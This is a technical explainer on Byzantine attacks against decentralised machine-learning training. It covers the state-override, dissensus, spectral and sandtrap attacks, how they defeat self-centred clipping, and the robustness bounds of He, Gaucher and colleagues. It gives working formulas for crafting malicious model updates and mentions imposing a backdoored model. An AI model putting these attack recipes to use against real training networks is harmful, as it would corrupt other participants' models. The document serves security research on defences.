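A message that moves one neighbour to the attacker's chosen model will usually not do the same to another. Suppose the attacker has a second neighbour, $k$, which is at 5 and has honest neighbours at 3 and 7. These three values add up to 15, so the attacker must send $k$ 25 to bring the average to 10. If the attacker sent 31 again, $k$ would move to 11.5. Raynal and colleagues therefore let the attacker send inconsistent messages, each calculated for one recipient.

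A complete network with equal weights is an exception. All honest participants average the same set of models, so the same message overwrites all of them. A protocol that forced the attacker to send everyone identical copies would not protect this network.

In a sparser network, the attacker can directly overwrite only its neighbours' models. Those neighbours then send the target to their own neighbours, altered slightly by their latest training step. The attacker cancels that change in the next averaging step, because the sum it subtracts includes each neighbour's own trained model. Its neighbours therefore behave like additional stubborn participants who return to the target after every round.

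On a torus of nine participants, the state-override attack takes about ten rounds to reduce the honest models' distance from the target to 1% of its original value. The fixed-value attack, in which the attacker sends the target every round, takes about 50. These figures assume that every participant gives a weight of 1/5 to its own model and to each neighbour's, and that there is no local training. The attacker has four neighbours, and each of the other four honest participants is linked to two of them. Under the state-override attack, the distance of these four remote participants from the target falls by 40% in every round after the first. Under the fixed-value attack, the distances shrink by only about 9% per round in the long run.

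The attack does not cancel the remote participants' training steps, so with a constant step size these participants only come close to the target, as under the fixed-value attack. The state-override attacker works faster and controls its neighbours exactly, but it needs far more information.

### What the attacker has to know, and when

To overwrite a neighbour exactly, the attacker must know every model that the neighbour is about to average, including the neighbour's own, and the weight of each before it sends its message. Pasquini and colleagues therefore assume a "rushing" attacker, which waits for everyone else's messages before sending its own. The attacker doesn't need any training data or knowledge of what happens in parts of the network that have no link to its victim.

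An honest participant sends the same model to all its neighbours. The attacker can therefore see everything a victim receives if it is itself linked to all of the victim's neighbours. In symbols, with $N(v)$ for the victim's neighbours and $N(b)$ for the attacker's, each including the participant itself, the condition is

$$N(v) \subseteq N(b).$$

In a network where every user has four neighbours, a newcomer that wants to overwrite one user's model needs five links, one to the victim and one to each of the victim's four neighbours. Raynal and colleagues consider this realistic because decentralised protocols let participants choose their neighbours. An attacker could even connect to every user.

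The condition quickly becomes harder to meet as the number of victims grows. If it holds for all of the attacker's neighbours, then every neighbour of a neighbour is also a neighbour of the attacker, and so on through the whole network. In a connected network, an attacker can therefore see enough to overwrite all its neighbours only if it has a link to every participant. With fewer links, it could overwrite the users whose inputs it sees in full and send the others the target model itself. It could also guess the missing models from those it sees, which should work better when the participants have similar data.

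The networks in which Raynal and colleagues tested the attack do not meet the condition. In their torus, each of the attacker's neighbours is linked to two participants whose messages the attacker does not receive. In their dumbbell, the attacker has two neighbours with five links each, so at least three of each neighbour's inputs come from participants with no link to the attacker. These attacks therefore depended on the assumption that the attacker is omniscient.

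The attacker can more easily get around the need to send last. If all participants must send at the same time, it can use the models from the previous round. Suppose it has seen 2, 3 and 4 and sends 31, but the honest models have since moved to 2.2, 3.1 and 4.1. The victim's model becomes 10.1 instead of 10. The error is the weighted sum of the honest models' latest changes, so it can't exceed the largest of them, however many neighbours the victim has.

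In the first round, the attacker can base its guesses of its neighbours' messages on the public parameters that everyone starts from. In the second round, the target is the best guess for the next message from a neighbour it has just overwritten, because that neighbour's previous message dates from before the takeover.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the approximation in a small network where the victim averaged its own model with the attacker's and one other. The attacker controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's model, and nearly 100% by the end of training. The high figure is plausible because training steps are usually small compared with the distance to the target. It would be lower if participants trained for a long time between exchanges.

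Hiding the models is a more promising way to obstruct the attack. Secure aggregation protocols use cryptography to reveal the sum of several participants' models but not the individual ones. Pasquini and colleagues discuss using them to stop attacks that require individual models, but warn that secure aggregation adds substantial overhead. They also warn that an attacker who controls two participants can recover a victim's model by arranging for the two to receive sums that differ only by that model.

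The state-override attack may not need this trick, because its formula uses only the sum. In a complete network with equal weights, the attacker receives the same sum as everyone else. The attacker can subtract its own message from last round's sum and use the remainder for its next message, without seeing any individual model.

### The test against self-centred clipping

Under self-centred clipping, a user caps the difference between each neighbour's model and its own at a maximum length, the clipping radius, so no single message can overwrite the user's model at once. Raynal and colleagues tested whether the attack still works over many rounds.

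Eight honest users and one attacker trained a small image-recognition network on MNIST, with the digits split by class among the users. The network had two convolutional layers, which look for local patterns in an image, followed by two fully connected ones. Training lasted 300 epochs (rounds of training and exchange) at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The attacker's target was a model with every parameter set to zero.

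They used two settings for the clipping radius. One was a constant radius of 1. The other, which they call "ideal", adapts in each round to how far the user's model is from those of its honest neighbours. The honest users' average accuracy at the end was as follows:

| Network | Clipping radius | No attack | State-override attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | Ideal | 83.9% | 9.8% |
| Torus | Constant | 87.0% | 9.8% |
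| Dumbbell | Ideal | 62.6% | 9.8% |
| Dumbbell | Constant | 80.8% | 9.8% |

A constant prediction explains the 9.8% accuracy better than the random predictions to which Raynal and colleagues attribute it. An all-zero network gives all ten digits the same score for every image, so software that breaks ties by taking the first option always predicts 0. The MNIST test set contains 980 zeros among its 10,000 images, which is exactly 9.8%.

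Accuracy alone couldn't prove that the attacker had imposed its target, because many useless models score about 10%. The distance to the target is better evidence. In the dumbbell with the ideal radius, the squared distance between the target and the models of the attacker's neighbours fell from 82 to 1 within 30 epochs. By epoch 60 it was below 0.01 for every user. In the slowest of the four cases, the attacker overwrote everyone's model within 150 epochs. For comparison, Raynal and colleagues note that training runs in He and colleagues' experiments last between a thousand and a million rounds.

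The takeover was faster in the torus than in the dumbbell. The attacker has more neighbours in the torus, and they give its messages more weight. The difference in speed was small, however, and the outcome was the same.

These results show that clipping did not stop an omniscient attacker from driving everyone's model to zero, but not that the attacker had to be omniscient. In the example with the target of 10, suppose that $i$, which is at 2, clips with a radius of 1. It then clips both a state-override message of 31 and a fixed-value message of 10 to 3. With many parameters, the two messages can point in different directions, but the directions are nearly the same as long as the honest models are much closer to one another than to the target. An attacker that knew nothing and sent the target every time might therefore have made similar progress at first.

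Cancelling helps more once the victim is close to the target. Suppose $i$ has reached 10 while its two honest neighbours are still at 9.5. If the attacker sends 10, the average pulls $i$ back to 9.75. If it sends 11, which is within the radius, $i$ stays at 10. Raynal and colleagues did not test an attacker that simply sends the target, so it is unclear how much cancelling contributed to the attack's speed or to how close the victim ended up to the target.

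### How the attacker enlarges an adaptive radius

The takeover was faster with the ideal radius than with the constant one. The formula for the ideal radius is

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,\big\|x_i^{t+1/2}-x_j^{t+1/2}\big\|^2},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the total weight that $i$ gives to Byzantine neighbours. The radius is wide when honest models differ a lot and narrow when they agree. A user can't calculate it in practice, because it would have to know which of its neighbours are honest. Raynal and colleagues gave users this knowledge anyway, which ought to have been a favour to the defence.

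The formula excludes the attacker's own message but includes its effects on honest users. Suppose $i$ gives equal weight to the attacker and to three honest neighbours, each at a distance of 0.1 from $i$. The radius is then about 0.17. If the attacker has dragged one of the three to a distance of 5, the formula still counts that neighbour as honest, and the radius rises to about 5. The attacker can then make larger changes to $i$ as well.

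Raynal and colleagues found that at the start of training the radius was up to 1,000 times as large under attack as without one. Part of this ratio probably arises because all users begin with identical parameters, so the normal radius is very small at first and even a modest disturbance is large by comparison. But the attack did finish sooner, and the attacker had not been trying to enlarge the radius. Raynal and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do so deliberately, by first pushing the honest models apart with the dissensus attack and only then sending large changes.

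In 2024, Raynal and Troncoso tested the preparatory step with a radius that users can actually calculate, the square root of the average squared distance to all received models, honest or not. The dissensus attack almost tripled this radius on average. They conclude that the attacker could then take over three times as fast, which assumes that takeover speed is proportional to the radius.

An attacker that sends a more distant model could gain much more from such a radius, because its own message now counts in the formula. Suppose a user averages nine models with equal weights and the attacker's is at a distance of 270. Even if the other eight are identical, the radius is √(270²/9) = 90. The user shortens the attacker's difference to 90, gives it a weight of 1/9, and moves by 10. At a distance of 2,700, the user would move by 100, so this kind of radius sets no fixed limit on how far a single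 message can move the user.

The attacker can't enlarge the constant radius of 1. Using it slowed the takeover, but the honest users still ended at 9.8% accuracy. The constant radius also did better than the ideal radius when there was no attack, with 80.8% accuracy in the dumbbell compared with 62.6%.

### Can the attacker really choose any model?

Against plain averaging, the attacker can impose any chosen model $x^*$, at least on its own neighbours. The derivation makes no assumption about $x^*$, so the attacker's message works as well for a useful model as for a useless one. The evidence for attacks on clipping is much narrower. Raynal and colleagues describe the target as arbitrary but tested only the all-zero model, which they chose for simplicity. Raynal and Troncoso used the same target in 2024.

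Zero may be an unusually easy target, although none of these experiments tested this. Clipping makes the takeover gradual, so honest training has time to counteract it. How strongly it does so depends on the gradient, which is very small when the weights of a network with several layers are near zero.

Imagine a network with four layers and a single weight in each. Between the layers is the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For an input of 1 and positive weights, the output is

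$$w_1 w_2 w_3 w_4.$$

The effect of a small change in one weight is the product of the other three. This product is 1 if all the weights are 1, 0.001 if they are all 0.1, and zero if they are all zero. Training changes each weight according to its effect on the output, so it leaves them all unchanged when they are zero.

The same holds for larger networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies fully connected ReLU networks without biases, the constants that layers usually add to their outputs. In these networks, the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero. Near that point, the part of the loss that depends on the weights shrinks with the $L$-th power of their size, where $L$ is the number of layers, and the gradient shrinks with the power $L-1$. In a four-layer network, making the weights ten times smaller therefore makes the gradient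 about a thousand times smaller.

Training can leave this region, but only slowly. According to the formulas of Bantzis and colleagues, a four-layer network that starts ten times closer to zero takes roughly a hundred times as long to escape. Once an attacker has pushed the honest users' models close to zero, their training would do little to counteract the attack, so the attacker could probably stop sending messages for a while and the models would stay near zero.

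The network in the MNIST test also had four layers with weights. If it used ReLU, as networks of this kind normally do, the argument should apply to it at least roughly, though its biases could make a small difference. At the all-zero point, only the ten biases that feed directly into the digit scores can have a gradient. Adjusting them makes some digits likelier overall but doesn't help the network tell one image from another.

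The all-zero model is also fairly close to where training begins, because networks usually start with small random parameters centred on zero. The honest models began at a distance of about 9 from it, whereas two unrelated sets of random parameters of that size would be about 13 apart. A random target would therefore take longer to reach, but not dramatically longer.

A model that confidently gives wrong answers would be a harder target. Its loss on the users' data is high and its gradient can be steep, so every training step would pull the users away from it. A rough calculation still does not rule the attack out. With a radius of 1 and a weight of 1/5, the attacker can move a neighbour by up to 0.2 per round. At a learning rate of 0.01, training alone could undo this only if the gradient's length were about 20. But the victim's honest neighbours that the attacker has not yet overwritten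 also pull it back, each by up to 0.2 per round, and the attacker does not help remote users stay at the target.

The most useful target for an attacker would be a working model with a backdoor, an example Raynal and colleagues give. Such a model has a low loss on ordinary data, so honest training might resist it only weakly too. Users would also have less reason for alarm than with a network that answers 0 to every image, because the imposed model would do well on their own test data. But the attacker would first have to build the model, which takes suitable training data and more effort than writing down a list of zeros.

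## Why a proof of robustness did not stop the attack

Raynal and colleagues drove every honest user's model to zero even though those users were applying self-centred clipping, which He and colleagues had proved robust. The two results are compatible because the proof covers attackers with far less weight than the one in the test, and it assumes a clipping radius that users can't calculate. If the radius is fixed instead, an attacker can keep pushing the honest models a little further in every round, because the clipping rule doesn't limit the total shift.

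### One clipped averaging step

After local training, participant $i$ takes the difference between each neighbour's model and its own. It shortens any difference longer than the clipping radius $\tau_i$ to exactly that length, then averages as usual:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\sum_j W_{ij}\Big(x_i^{t+1/2}+\mathrm{clip}\big(x_j^{t+1/2}-x_i^{t+1/2},\,\tau_i\big)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{clip}(z,\tau)=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\Big)\,z.$$

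Clipping changes the length of a difference but not its direction. For a model with two parameters, a difference of (3, 4) has length 5, and clipping it to a radius of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8).

In the state-override example, a participant at 2 averages its own model with honest ones at 3 and 4 and the attacker's message of 31, each with weight 1/4. Plain averaging would move the participant to 10. The three received values differ from its own by 1, 2 and 29, and clipping with a radius of 1 makes each difference 1, so the participant moves by only 3/4, to 2.75. If the attacker had sent −1,000 instead, the participant would have moved to 2.25. The attacker can therefore shift the result by at most 1/4 in either direction, however extreme its message.

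The rule shortened the difference to the honest neighbour at 4 as well, so a small radius limits the attacker but also slows the spread of honest information.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem concerns a single averaging step without training. Let $\bar x^t$ be the average of the honest models, and let $\rho^2$ be their mean squared distance from it. Let $\delta_{\max}$ be the largest total weight that any honest participant gives to attackers, and let $\gamma$ be the spectral gap of the honest subgraph, calculated as though each participant kept the attackers' share for itself. With the right radius, one clipped step gives

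$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|x_i^{t+1}-\bar x^t\|^2\le\big(1-\gamma+c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\big)^2\rho^2,\qquad \|\bar x^{t+1}-\bar x^t\|^2\le c^2\,\delta_{\max}\,\rho^2,$$

where $c$ is a constant and both bounds hold on average over any randomness in the models.

In the first bound, averaging removes a share $\gamma$ of the disagreement, and the attackers can restore a share $c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}$. The honest models are guaranteed to get closer to their original average only if $c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}<\gamma$. The square root helps the attackers, because a weight of 1% enters the formula as 10%.

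The second bound limits how far the attackers can move the honest average in one step. The limit is proportional to the disagreement $\rho$, so attackers can't move participants who already agree. If the disagreement shrinks in every step, the movements form a geometric series, and their sum is at most

$$\frac{c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}}{\gamma-c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}}\;\rho.$$

The total is finite, but it grows without limit as the attackers' share approaches the threshold.

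A second theorem adds training. Let $f$ be the average loss of the honest participants, and let $\zeta^2$ be a limit on the heterogeneity of their data, measured by how much their gradients differ. If $\delta_{\max}$ is small enough compared with $\gamma^2$, the squared gradient of $f$ at the honest average, taken over the whole run, falls to the order of

$$\frac{\delta_{\max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}+\varepsilon,$$

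where $\varepsilon$ shrinks as training goes on. The first term stays. Halving the spectral gap quadruples it, and so does doubling $\zeta$. It disappears only if there are no attackers or if all honest participants have the same kind of data.

A rough calculation explains the form of the term that stays. In each round, training with step size $\eta$ pulls the honest models apart by about $\eta\zeta$, and averaging removes a share $\gamma$ of their disagreement. The disagreement therefore levels off near $\eta\zeta/\gamma$. By the first theorem, the attackers can then move the average by about $\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\,\eta\zeta/\gamma$ per round, while training moves it by $\eta$ times the gradient. These two movements balance when the gradient is about $\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\,\zeta/\gamma$, and squaring this gives the term.

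He et al. tested how the error of clipping depends on $\delta_{\max}/\gamma^2$ in a small averaging problem. Four honest participants started at 0, 0, 200 and 200, and two attackers were linked to the middle two. As the weights varied, the final error rose almost linearly with $\delta_{\max}/\gamma^2$, but not with $\delta_{\max}$ or $1/\gamma^2$ alone.

The second theorem guarantees only that the honest models end up near a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the model isn't necessarily good. If the network used ReLU, the all-zero model in the 2023 attack is close to a stationary point, because training can change only a few biases there, and their gradient is small when the ten digits are about equally common. The honest models could therefore settle at the attacker's target without violating the theorem, even in a network where it applied.

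### The constant in the appendix

The main text of the paper leaves the constants open. In the appendix, $c=\sqrt{32}$, so the first theorem is useful only when

$$\delta_{\max}<\frac{\gamma^2}{32}.$$

Even in a complete network, where $\gamma$ is close to 1, this allows the attackers only about 3% of the weight. A single attacker is within the limit if there are at least 34 fully linked participants. The proof of the second theorem needs $\delta_{\max}\le\gamma^2/10{,}240$, which takes more than 10,000 fully linked participants per attacker. At that limit, the remaining term is still about $3\zeta^2$. He and colleagues note that more careful inequalities would improve the constants, so these limits come from their proofs and don't show where clipping starts to fail.

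In the nine-participant torus, with weights of 1/5, the spectral gap is 0.4. The first theorem then allows an attacker weight of at most 0.005, but the attacker had 0.2, 40 times the limit. If users leave their own model out of the average, the weights are 1/4 and the factor is 32. In the dumbbell with balanced weights, the gap is about 0.06 and the attacker's weight is roughly 1,500 times the limit.

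Raynal and colleagues nevertheless say that their set-up fulfilled all the assumptions on the graph and the parameters. The torus does meet the numbered assumptions about the network, because its honest subgraph is connected and its weights are symmetric and sum to one. The dumbbell fails the symmetry condition. The limit on the attacker's weight appears in the second theorem, not among the numbered assumptions. It is written as $\delta_{\max}=\mathcal O(\gamma^2)$, which shows how the limit scales with $\gamma$ but not how large it is.

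The conclusion of the clipping paper also makes the limit on the attacker share look higher than it is. It says clipping "provably ensures robustness" in an example with a spectral gap of 0.35 and an attacker share of 10%, but the constant in the appendix gives a limit of about 0.4% for that gap. A reader who relied on the example would have thought the torus was only slightly outside the guarantee.

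Exceeding the limit doesn't make failure certain. He et al. tested clipping on a torus of nine honest participants with two extra attackers and a reported gap of 0.131. The limit for this network is about 0.05%, and an honest participant next to an attacker gave that attacker well over 10%. Clipping still did better than the other filters against four attacks from the federated-learning literature. These included reversing signs, training on wrong labels, and sending models that differ from the honest ones by less than their natural spread. None of the four attacks tried to move the participants to a target model.

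### Drift under a fixed radius

The theorems also assume the "ideal" radius. The MNIST experiments of He and colleagues instead used a constant radius of 1 by default, which Raynal and colleagues also tested. A constant radius lacks the property that kept the total movement finite.

To see why, leave training aside and follow the average of the honest models. Suppose that honest neighbours give each other equal weights and that everyone uses the same radius $\tau$. Clipping pulls $i$ towards $j$ by $W_{ij}\,\mathrm{clip}(x_j-x_i,\tau)$, and it pulls $j$ towards $i$ by the same amount in the opposite direction. These pulls cancel in the average, for every honest pair. The attacker's pulls have no counterpart, because its own model isn't part of the honest average. What remains is

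$$\bar x^{t+1}-\bar x^t=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}W_{ib}\,\mathrm{clip}(m_i-x_i,\tau),$$

where $b$ is the attacker and $m_i$ its message to $i$. Each term can be as long as $W_{ib}\tau$. On the torus, the attacker has four neighbours who each give it a weight of 1/5, so with a radius of 1 the average of the eight honest models can move by

$$\frac{4\times\frac15\times 1}{8}=0.1$$

in every round. The attacker achieves this by sending all four neighbours distant models in the same direction.

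In the 2023 test, the honest models began at a distance of about 9 from the all-zero target. At 0.1 per round, their average could cover this distance in about 90 rounds if training did not pull it back. The slowest of the four takeovers took at most 150 epochs, so simple drift could plausibly explain the observed speed. In the dumbbell, the unequal weights keep the honest users' pulls on each other from cancelling in the ordinary average. The pulls do cancel in an average that weights each user by its number of neighbours, but the attacker can also move this average in every round.

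*Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), an early version of the work on breakdown bounds, warns that a constant radius adds a constant bias at each step, so participants would have to limit the number of steps to avoid "infinite drift". In the published version, Gaucher and colleagues add that no fixed radius can meet their definition of a robust rule. This is because a robust rule must leave honest participants' models unchanged when they are already identical, but a fixed radius still lets an attacker move each neighbour's model by the attacker's weight times the radius.

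A smaller radius only delays the attack. With a radius of 0.1, the average on the torus would need at least 900 rounds to travel a distance of 9, but a training run of many thousands of rounds would still give the attacker enough time. Honest participants who differ by more than 0.1 would also learn from one another more slowly.

### The dissensus attack

He and colleagues did test clipping against an attack that uses the network's structure. Their dissensus attack tries to keep the honest models apart. The attacker works out how far $i$'s honest neighbours will pull it, and sends a message that pulls the other way:

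$$m_i=x_i-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}W_{ik}(x_k-x_i)}{\sum_{j\ \text{Byzantine}}W_{ij}}.$$

The attacker chooses the strength $\varepsilon_i$. At $\varepsilon_i=1$, plain averaging leaves $i$'s model unchanged, as if $i$ had received nothing. Above 1, $i$'s model moves away from those of its honest neighbours.

In the running example, the honest neighbours at 3 and 4 would pull the victim's model up from 2 by (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75. The attacker's weight is 1/4, so at $\varepsilon_i=1$ it sends 2 − 0.75/0.25 = −1. The average of 2, 3, 4 and −1 is 2. The message is only 3 away from the victim's model, compared with 29 for the state-override message, and this distance shrinks as the honest models approach one another. This makes the message harder to detect with a filter based on distance.

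In a variant of the dumbbell with 11 honest participants and up to three attackers, accuracy under clipping fell markedly as the attackers' weight grew. When that weight was large, averaging the models of all honest participants gave a worse model than averaging within either group. The two groups had moved towards different solutions, and averaging neural networks trained to different solutions often produces a model that performs poorly.

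Clipping did better in a ring of five honest participants with similar data. Each participant also had two attackers as neighbours, and one had a third, so attackers outnumbered its honest neighbours three to two. Clipping with a radius of 0.1 withstood the dissensus attack, but two standard filters, one that takes a median and one that trims extreme values, failed once the third attacker was added.

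The dissensus attack is a poor test for drift in the honest participants' average. Suppose the attacker reaches every honest participant and uses the same strength for all. Under plain averaging, its pushes cancel across the honest participants, because each push is the reverse of an honest pull and the honest pulls cancel. Clipping may shorten the pushes unevenly, but they still have no common direction. A filter can therefore pass this test and still be vulnerable to an attacker that pulls everyone the same way.

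### Two worlds that look the same

He et al. proved that no rule can protect every network whose honest participants are connected. Their proof uses two groups, A and B, in which each member is linked to every other member of the same group. A single link joins the groups, and the attacker has one link to each. Every participant holds a number, and the honest ones want to find the average of their numbers. Everyone in A holds 0.

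- In the first world, everyone in B holds 0 too. The attacker pretends to A that it belongs to a third group, just like B, in which everyone holds 1. The correct average is 0.
- In the second world, everyone in B holds 1. The attacker pretends to belong to a group in which everyone holds 0. The correct average is 0.5.

In both worlds, A has one link to a group at 0 and one to a group at 1, and cannot tell which group exists. It must give the same answer in both worlds, so in one of them it is wrong by at least 0.25. As in Sundaram and Gharesifard's proof about exact algorithms, the attacker goes undetected because it behaves as honest participants with other data would.

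The attacker can do this with just two of the 9,903 links in a network with 100 participants in each group. Digital signatures could expose the invented group, but only if every participant already knew every other participant's identity, which He and colleagues consider unrealistic in this kind of network.

The 2023 dumbbell has the same shape, with four users in each group and the attacker linked to both ends of the bridge. No rule could therefore have guaranteed its users the full benefit of training together, but losing that benefit would have been a much smaller loss than the one they suffered. Group A could have ignored both outside links and trained on its own data, leaving the attacker with no influence on it. Clipping keeps both links open because it cannot distinguish the honest one from the attacker's, and the attacker used its link to move the models gradually to zero.

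### How much connectivity a guarantee needs

The two-worlds proof gives one bad network but no threshold. Gaucher and colleagues supply one. They call a rule robust on a network if communicating always brings the honest models closer, on average, to where their average was at the start:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|x_i^{\text{new}}-\bar x\|^2\le r\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|x_i-\bar x\|^2\quad\text{with } r<1.$$

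This is a modest demand, since participants who ignore all messages already achieve $r=1$. Let $\mu_2$ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph, and let $b$ be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest participant has, with every link counting equally. If all that is known about a network is a lower limit on $\mu_2$ and an upper limit on $b$, no rule can be guaranteed robust when the limits allow

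$$\mu_2\le 2b.$$

The proof in the 2024 version uses three groups of equal size. Each participant is linked to everyone else in its own group and to exactly $b$ participants in each of the other two. One group is Byzantine, and the honest subgraph formed by the other two has an algebraic connectivity of exactly $2b$.

Suppose that group A is at 0 and group B is at 1, so the honest average is 0.5. The attackers behave towards A like an honest group at −1. A can't tell which of the other two groups is honest, so the honest average could be 0.5 or −0.5. Moving in either direction would bring A closer to the average in one case and further from it in the other, so A can do no better than stay at 0. The attackers do the same to B by imitating a group at 2. More links within the groups don't help, because only the links between them matter.

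In a complete network, $\mu_2$ equals the number of honest participants and $b$ is the number of attackers. The condition for a guarantee to be possible, $\mu_2>2b$, then becomes the classical rule that fewer than a third of all participants may be Byzantine.

In the 2023 torus, removing the attacker leaves a network with $\mu_2=2$. Each of the attacker's neighbours has one Byzantine neighbour, so $2b$ is also 2, and the torus lies exactly at the limit. The dumbbell without its attacker is two groups of four joined by one link, for which

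$$\mu_2=3-\sqrt7\approx0.35.$$

That is less than a fifth of the 2 it would have to exceed.

The bound applies to a class of networks, not to each network in it. Gaucher and colleagues say that a rule may work on a particular network with $\mu_2\le2b$, and that a proof using other properties of the network might show this. Half of the honest users in the torus have no attacker among their neighbours, unlike in the three-group construction, so the bound doesn't prove that the torus was indefensible. It does mean that nobody could have inferred from $\mu_2$ and $b$ alone that the torus was safe, whichever filter its users chose. The two-worlds argument applies directly to the dumbbell.

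### A radius that users can calculate

A practical rule needs a radius that shrinks when honest participants agree and that a distant message can't inflate. He et al. suggest a rule of thumb that leaves out the farthest neighbours, up to the weight attackers might have, and calculates the radius from the rest. They found it worked well, but their theorems don't cover it.

The rule proposed by Gaucher and colleagues, called CS₊ for "clipped sum", has a proof of robustness. Each participant sorts its neighbours by how far their models are from its own and uses the $2b$-th largest distance as its clipping radius, where $b$ is the number of attackers among its neighbours that it wants to withstand. The participant has to choose $b$, but it doesn't need to know which neighbours are attackers.

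Suppose a participant has three honest neighbours at a distance of 0.1 and wants to withstand one attacker. The radius is the second-largest distance, so it stays at 0.1 whether the attacker sends a model at a distance of 270 or 2,700. In general, at most $b$ of the $2b$ farthest neighbours are attackers, so at least $b$ honest neighbours are at least as far away as the radius. If all the honest models are identical, the radius is zero and the attacker has no influence.

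An attacker can still enlarge the radius indirectly, as it can with the ideal radius. It first drags one honest neighbour's model away, then sends a model at least as distant, so the second-largest distance grows. The guarantee for CS₊ therefore depends on a network connected well enough to pull the neighbour's model back faster than the attacker can drag it away.

Gaucher and colleagues used one method to calculate when several rules are guaranteed to be robust, which makes the rules easy to compare:

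| Rule | Guaranteed if | Attackers tolerated in a complete network |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | $\mu_2>2b$ is necessary | fewer than 1/3 |
| CS₊ | $\mu_2>4b$ | fewer than 1/5 |
| Clipping with the ideal radius | $\mu_2>8b$ | fewer than 1/9 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | $\mu_2>8b$ | fewer than 1/9 |

Nearest-neighbour averaging discards the $b$ models farthest from a participant's own and averages the rest. This completely removes a distant attacker's model, but it also removes the models of honest neighbours whose data are unusual.

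The table also shows how loose the original proof for clipping was. In a complete network, the new analysis raises the tolerated share with the ideal radius from about 3% to about 11%. The 2024 version claimed even more, guaranteeing robustness for a rule similar to CS₊ almost as soon as $\mu_2$ exceeds $2b$. The published paper changed the rule and guarantees robustness only above $4b$. Gaucher and colleagues could close the remaining gap only with a radius that depends on knowing who is honest. It is an open question whether a rule that users can apply could also close it.

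None of these guarantees would have covered the 2023 tests. With one attacker, CS₊ needs the honest subgraph to have an algebraic connectivity above 4, and in the torus it is 2. If the same nine participants were all linked to one another, it would be 8 and CS₊ would be guaranteed robust, but the network would need 36 links instead of 18.

Even then, the proof guarantees only that honest participants come to agree under repeated averaging and that their total drift is finite. The bound on that drift can exceed their initial disagreement. For training, Gaucher and colleagues again prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, and this neighbourhood grows with heterogeneity. The follow-up paper *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut, 2026) proves convergence for averaging and only discusses how its approach might extend further.

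### The spectral attack

Gaucher and colleagues designed a stronger version of the dissensus attack, called the spectral attack, to test their rule. Dissensus increases disagreement as much as possible in the next round, but the network may remove much of that disagreement soon after. The spectral attack creates the kind of disagreement that lasts longest.

Any disagreement in a network is a sum of patterns, the eigenvectors of its Laplacian matrix, and averaging shrinks each pattern at its own rate. The slowest belongs to the algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$ and is called the Fiedler vector. In the 2023 dumbbell, it puts three users of one group at 1 and their bridge user at about 0.65, with the same values below zero in the other group. The attack multiplies each participant's entry by the amount of this pattern already present in the honest models:

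$$a_i=e_i\sum_{k\in H}e_k\,x_k,$$

where $e$ is the Fiedler vector. The attacker sends $i$ the model $x_i+s_i a_i$, and searches for the length $s_i$ that causes the largest error after $i$'s filter has acted. The two halves of the network move apart along the line where they are most weakly joined. The attacker needs the whole honest subgraph to calculate $e$, so this is another attack for an omniscient opponent.

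In the 2024 test, 26 honest participants formed two fully linked groups of 13, and each was also linked to eight participants in the other group. This gives $\mu_2=16$. Each honest participant had six Byzantine neighbours, so the network was not far above the limit of 12. Under the spectral attack, nearest-neighbour averaging failed to learn to read digits, while the early version of CS₊ and clipping with the rule-of-thumb radius both succeeded.

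The published paper repeated the MNIST test on the same honest network with 1 to 11 attackers per participant. On that network, CS₊ is guaranteed to be robust against up to three attackers per participant, and no rule can be guaranteed robust against eight or more. This time the spectral attack damaged clipping, as well as nearest-neighbour averaging, more than dissensus did, while CS₊ was highly resilient. Each training experiment ran only once, so small differences between the rules mean little. The averaging experiments are better evidence because they used six random starts.

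The 2024 test also included "Fall of Empires", an attack that resembles the 2023 takeover. The attackers push every honest model in the direction opposite to the honest average, which at first is towards zero. All the filters withstood it, including clipping with the rule-of-thumb radius. But each honest participant in that test had 20 honest neighbours, whereas the attacker's neighbours in the 2023 torus had three honest ones.

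## The sandtrap attack, which isolates one user

The sandtrap attack uses the cancelling message of the state-override attack against a single honest user. The attacker leaves the victim's links intact but cancels everything that arrives over them. The victim still exchanges models with its neighbours but learns only from its own data. Raynal and colleagues proposed the attack in 2023 and tested it against self-centred clipping.

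### The message to the victim

To isolate a victim $v$, the attacker $b$ chooses as its target the model that $v$ has just trained. The state-override formula then becomes

$$m_v=\frac{x_v^{t+1/2}-\sum_{j\ \text{honest}}W_{vj}\,x_j^{t+1/2}}{W_{vb}} .$$

Under plain averaging, the victim computes

$$x_v^{t+1}=\sum_{j\ \text{honest}}W_{vj}\,x_j^{t+1/2}+W_{vb}\,m_v=x_v^{t+1/2}.$$

The averaging step leaves the victim's model unchanged, so the victim starts the next round where its own training ended. If the attacker repeats this in every round, the victim finishes with the model it would have trained alone.

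Suppose the victim starts at 0, and each training step takes it halfway to its own optimum, 8. The victim has two honest neighbours and gives a weight of 1/4 to each of the four models.

- In round 1, the victim trains to 4 and both neighbours send 1. The attacker sends 10, and the average of 4, 1, 1 and 10 is 4.
- In round 2, the victim trains to 6 and the neighbours send 2 and 3. The attacker sends 13, and the average of 6, 2, 3 and 13 is 6.

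This is the dissensus message of He and colleagues at strength 1. The sandtrap is new in aiming it at one user while the rest of the network continues training.

With equal weights, the distance between the attacker's message and the victim's model is as large as the sum of the honest neighbours' differences from that model. This distance persists because the victim and its neighbours settle on different solutions, whereas in the state-override attack it shrinks once the neighbours reach the target. The attacker therefore has to keep sending conspicuous models until training ends.

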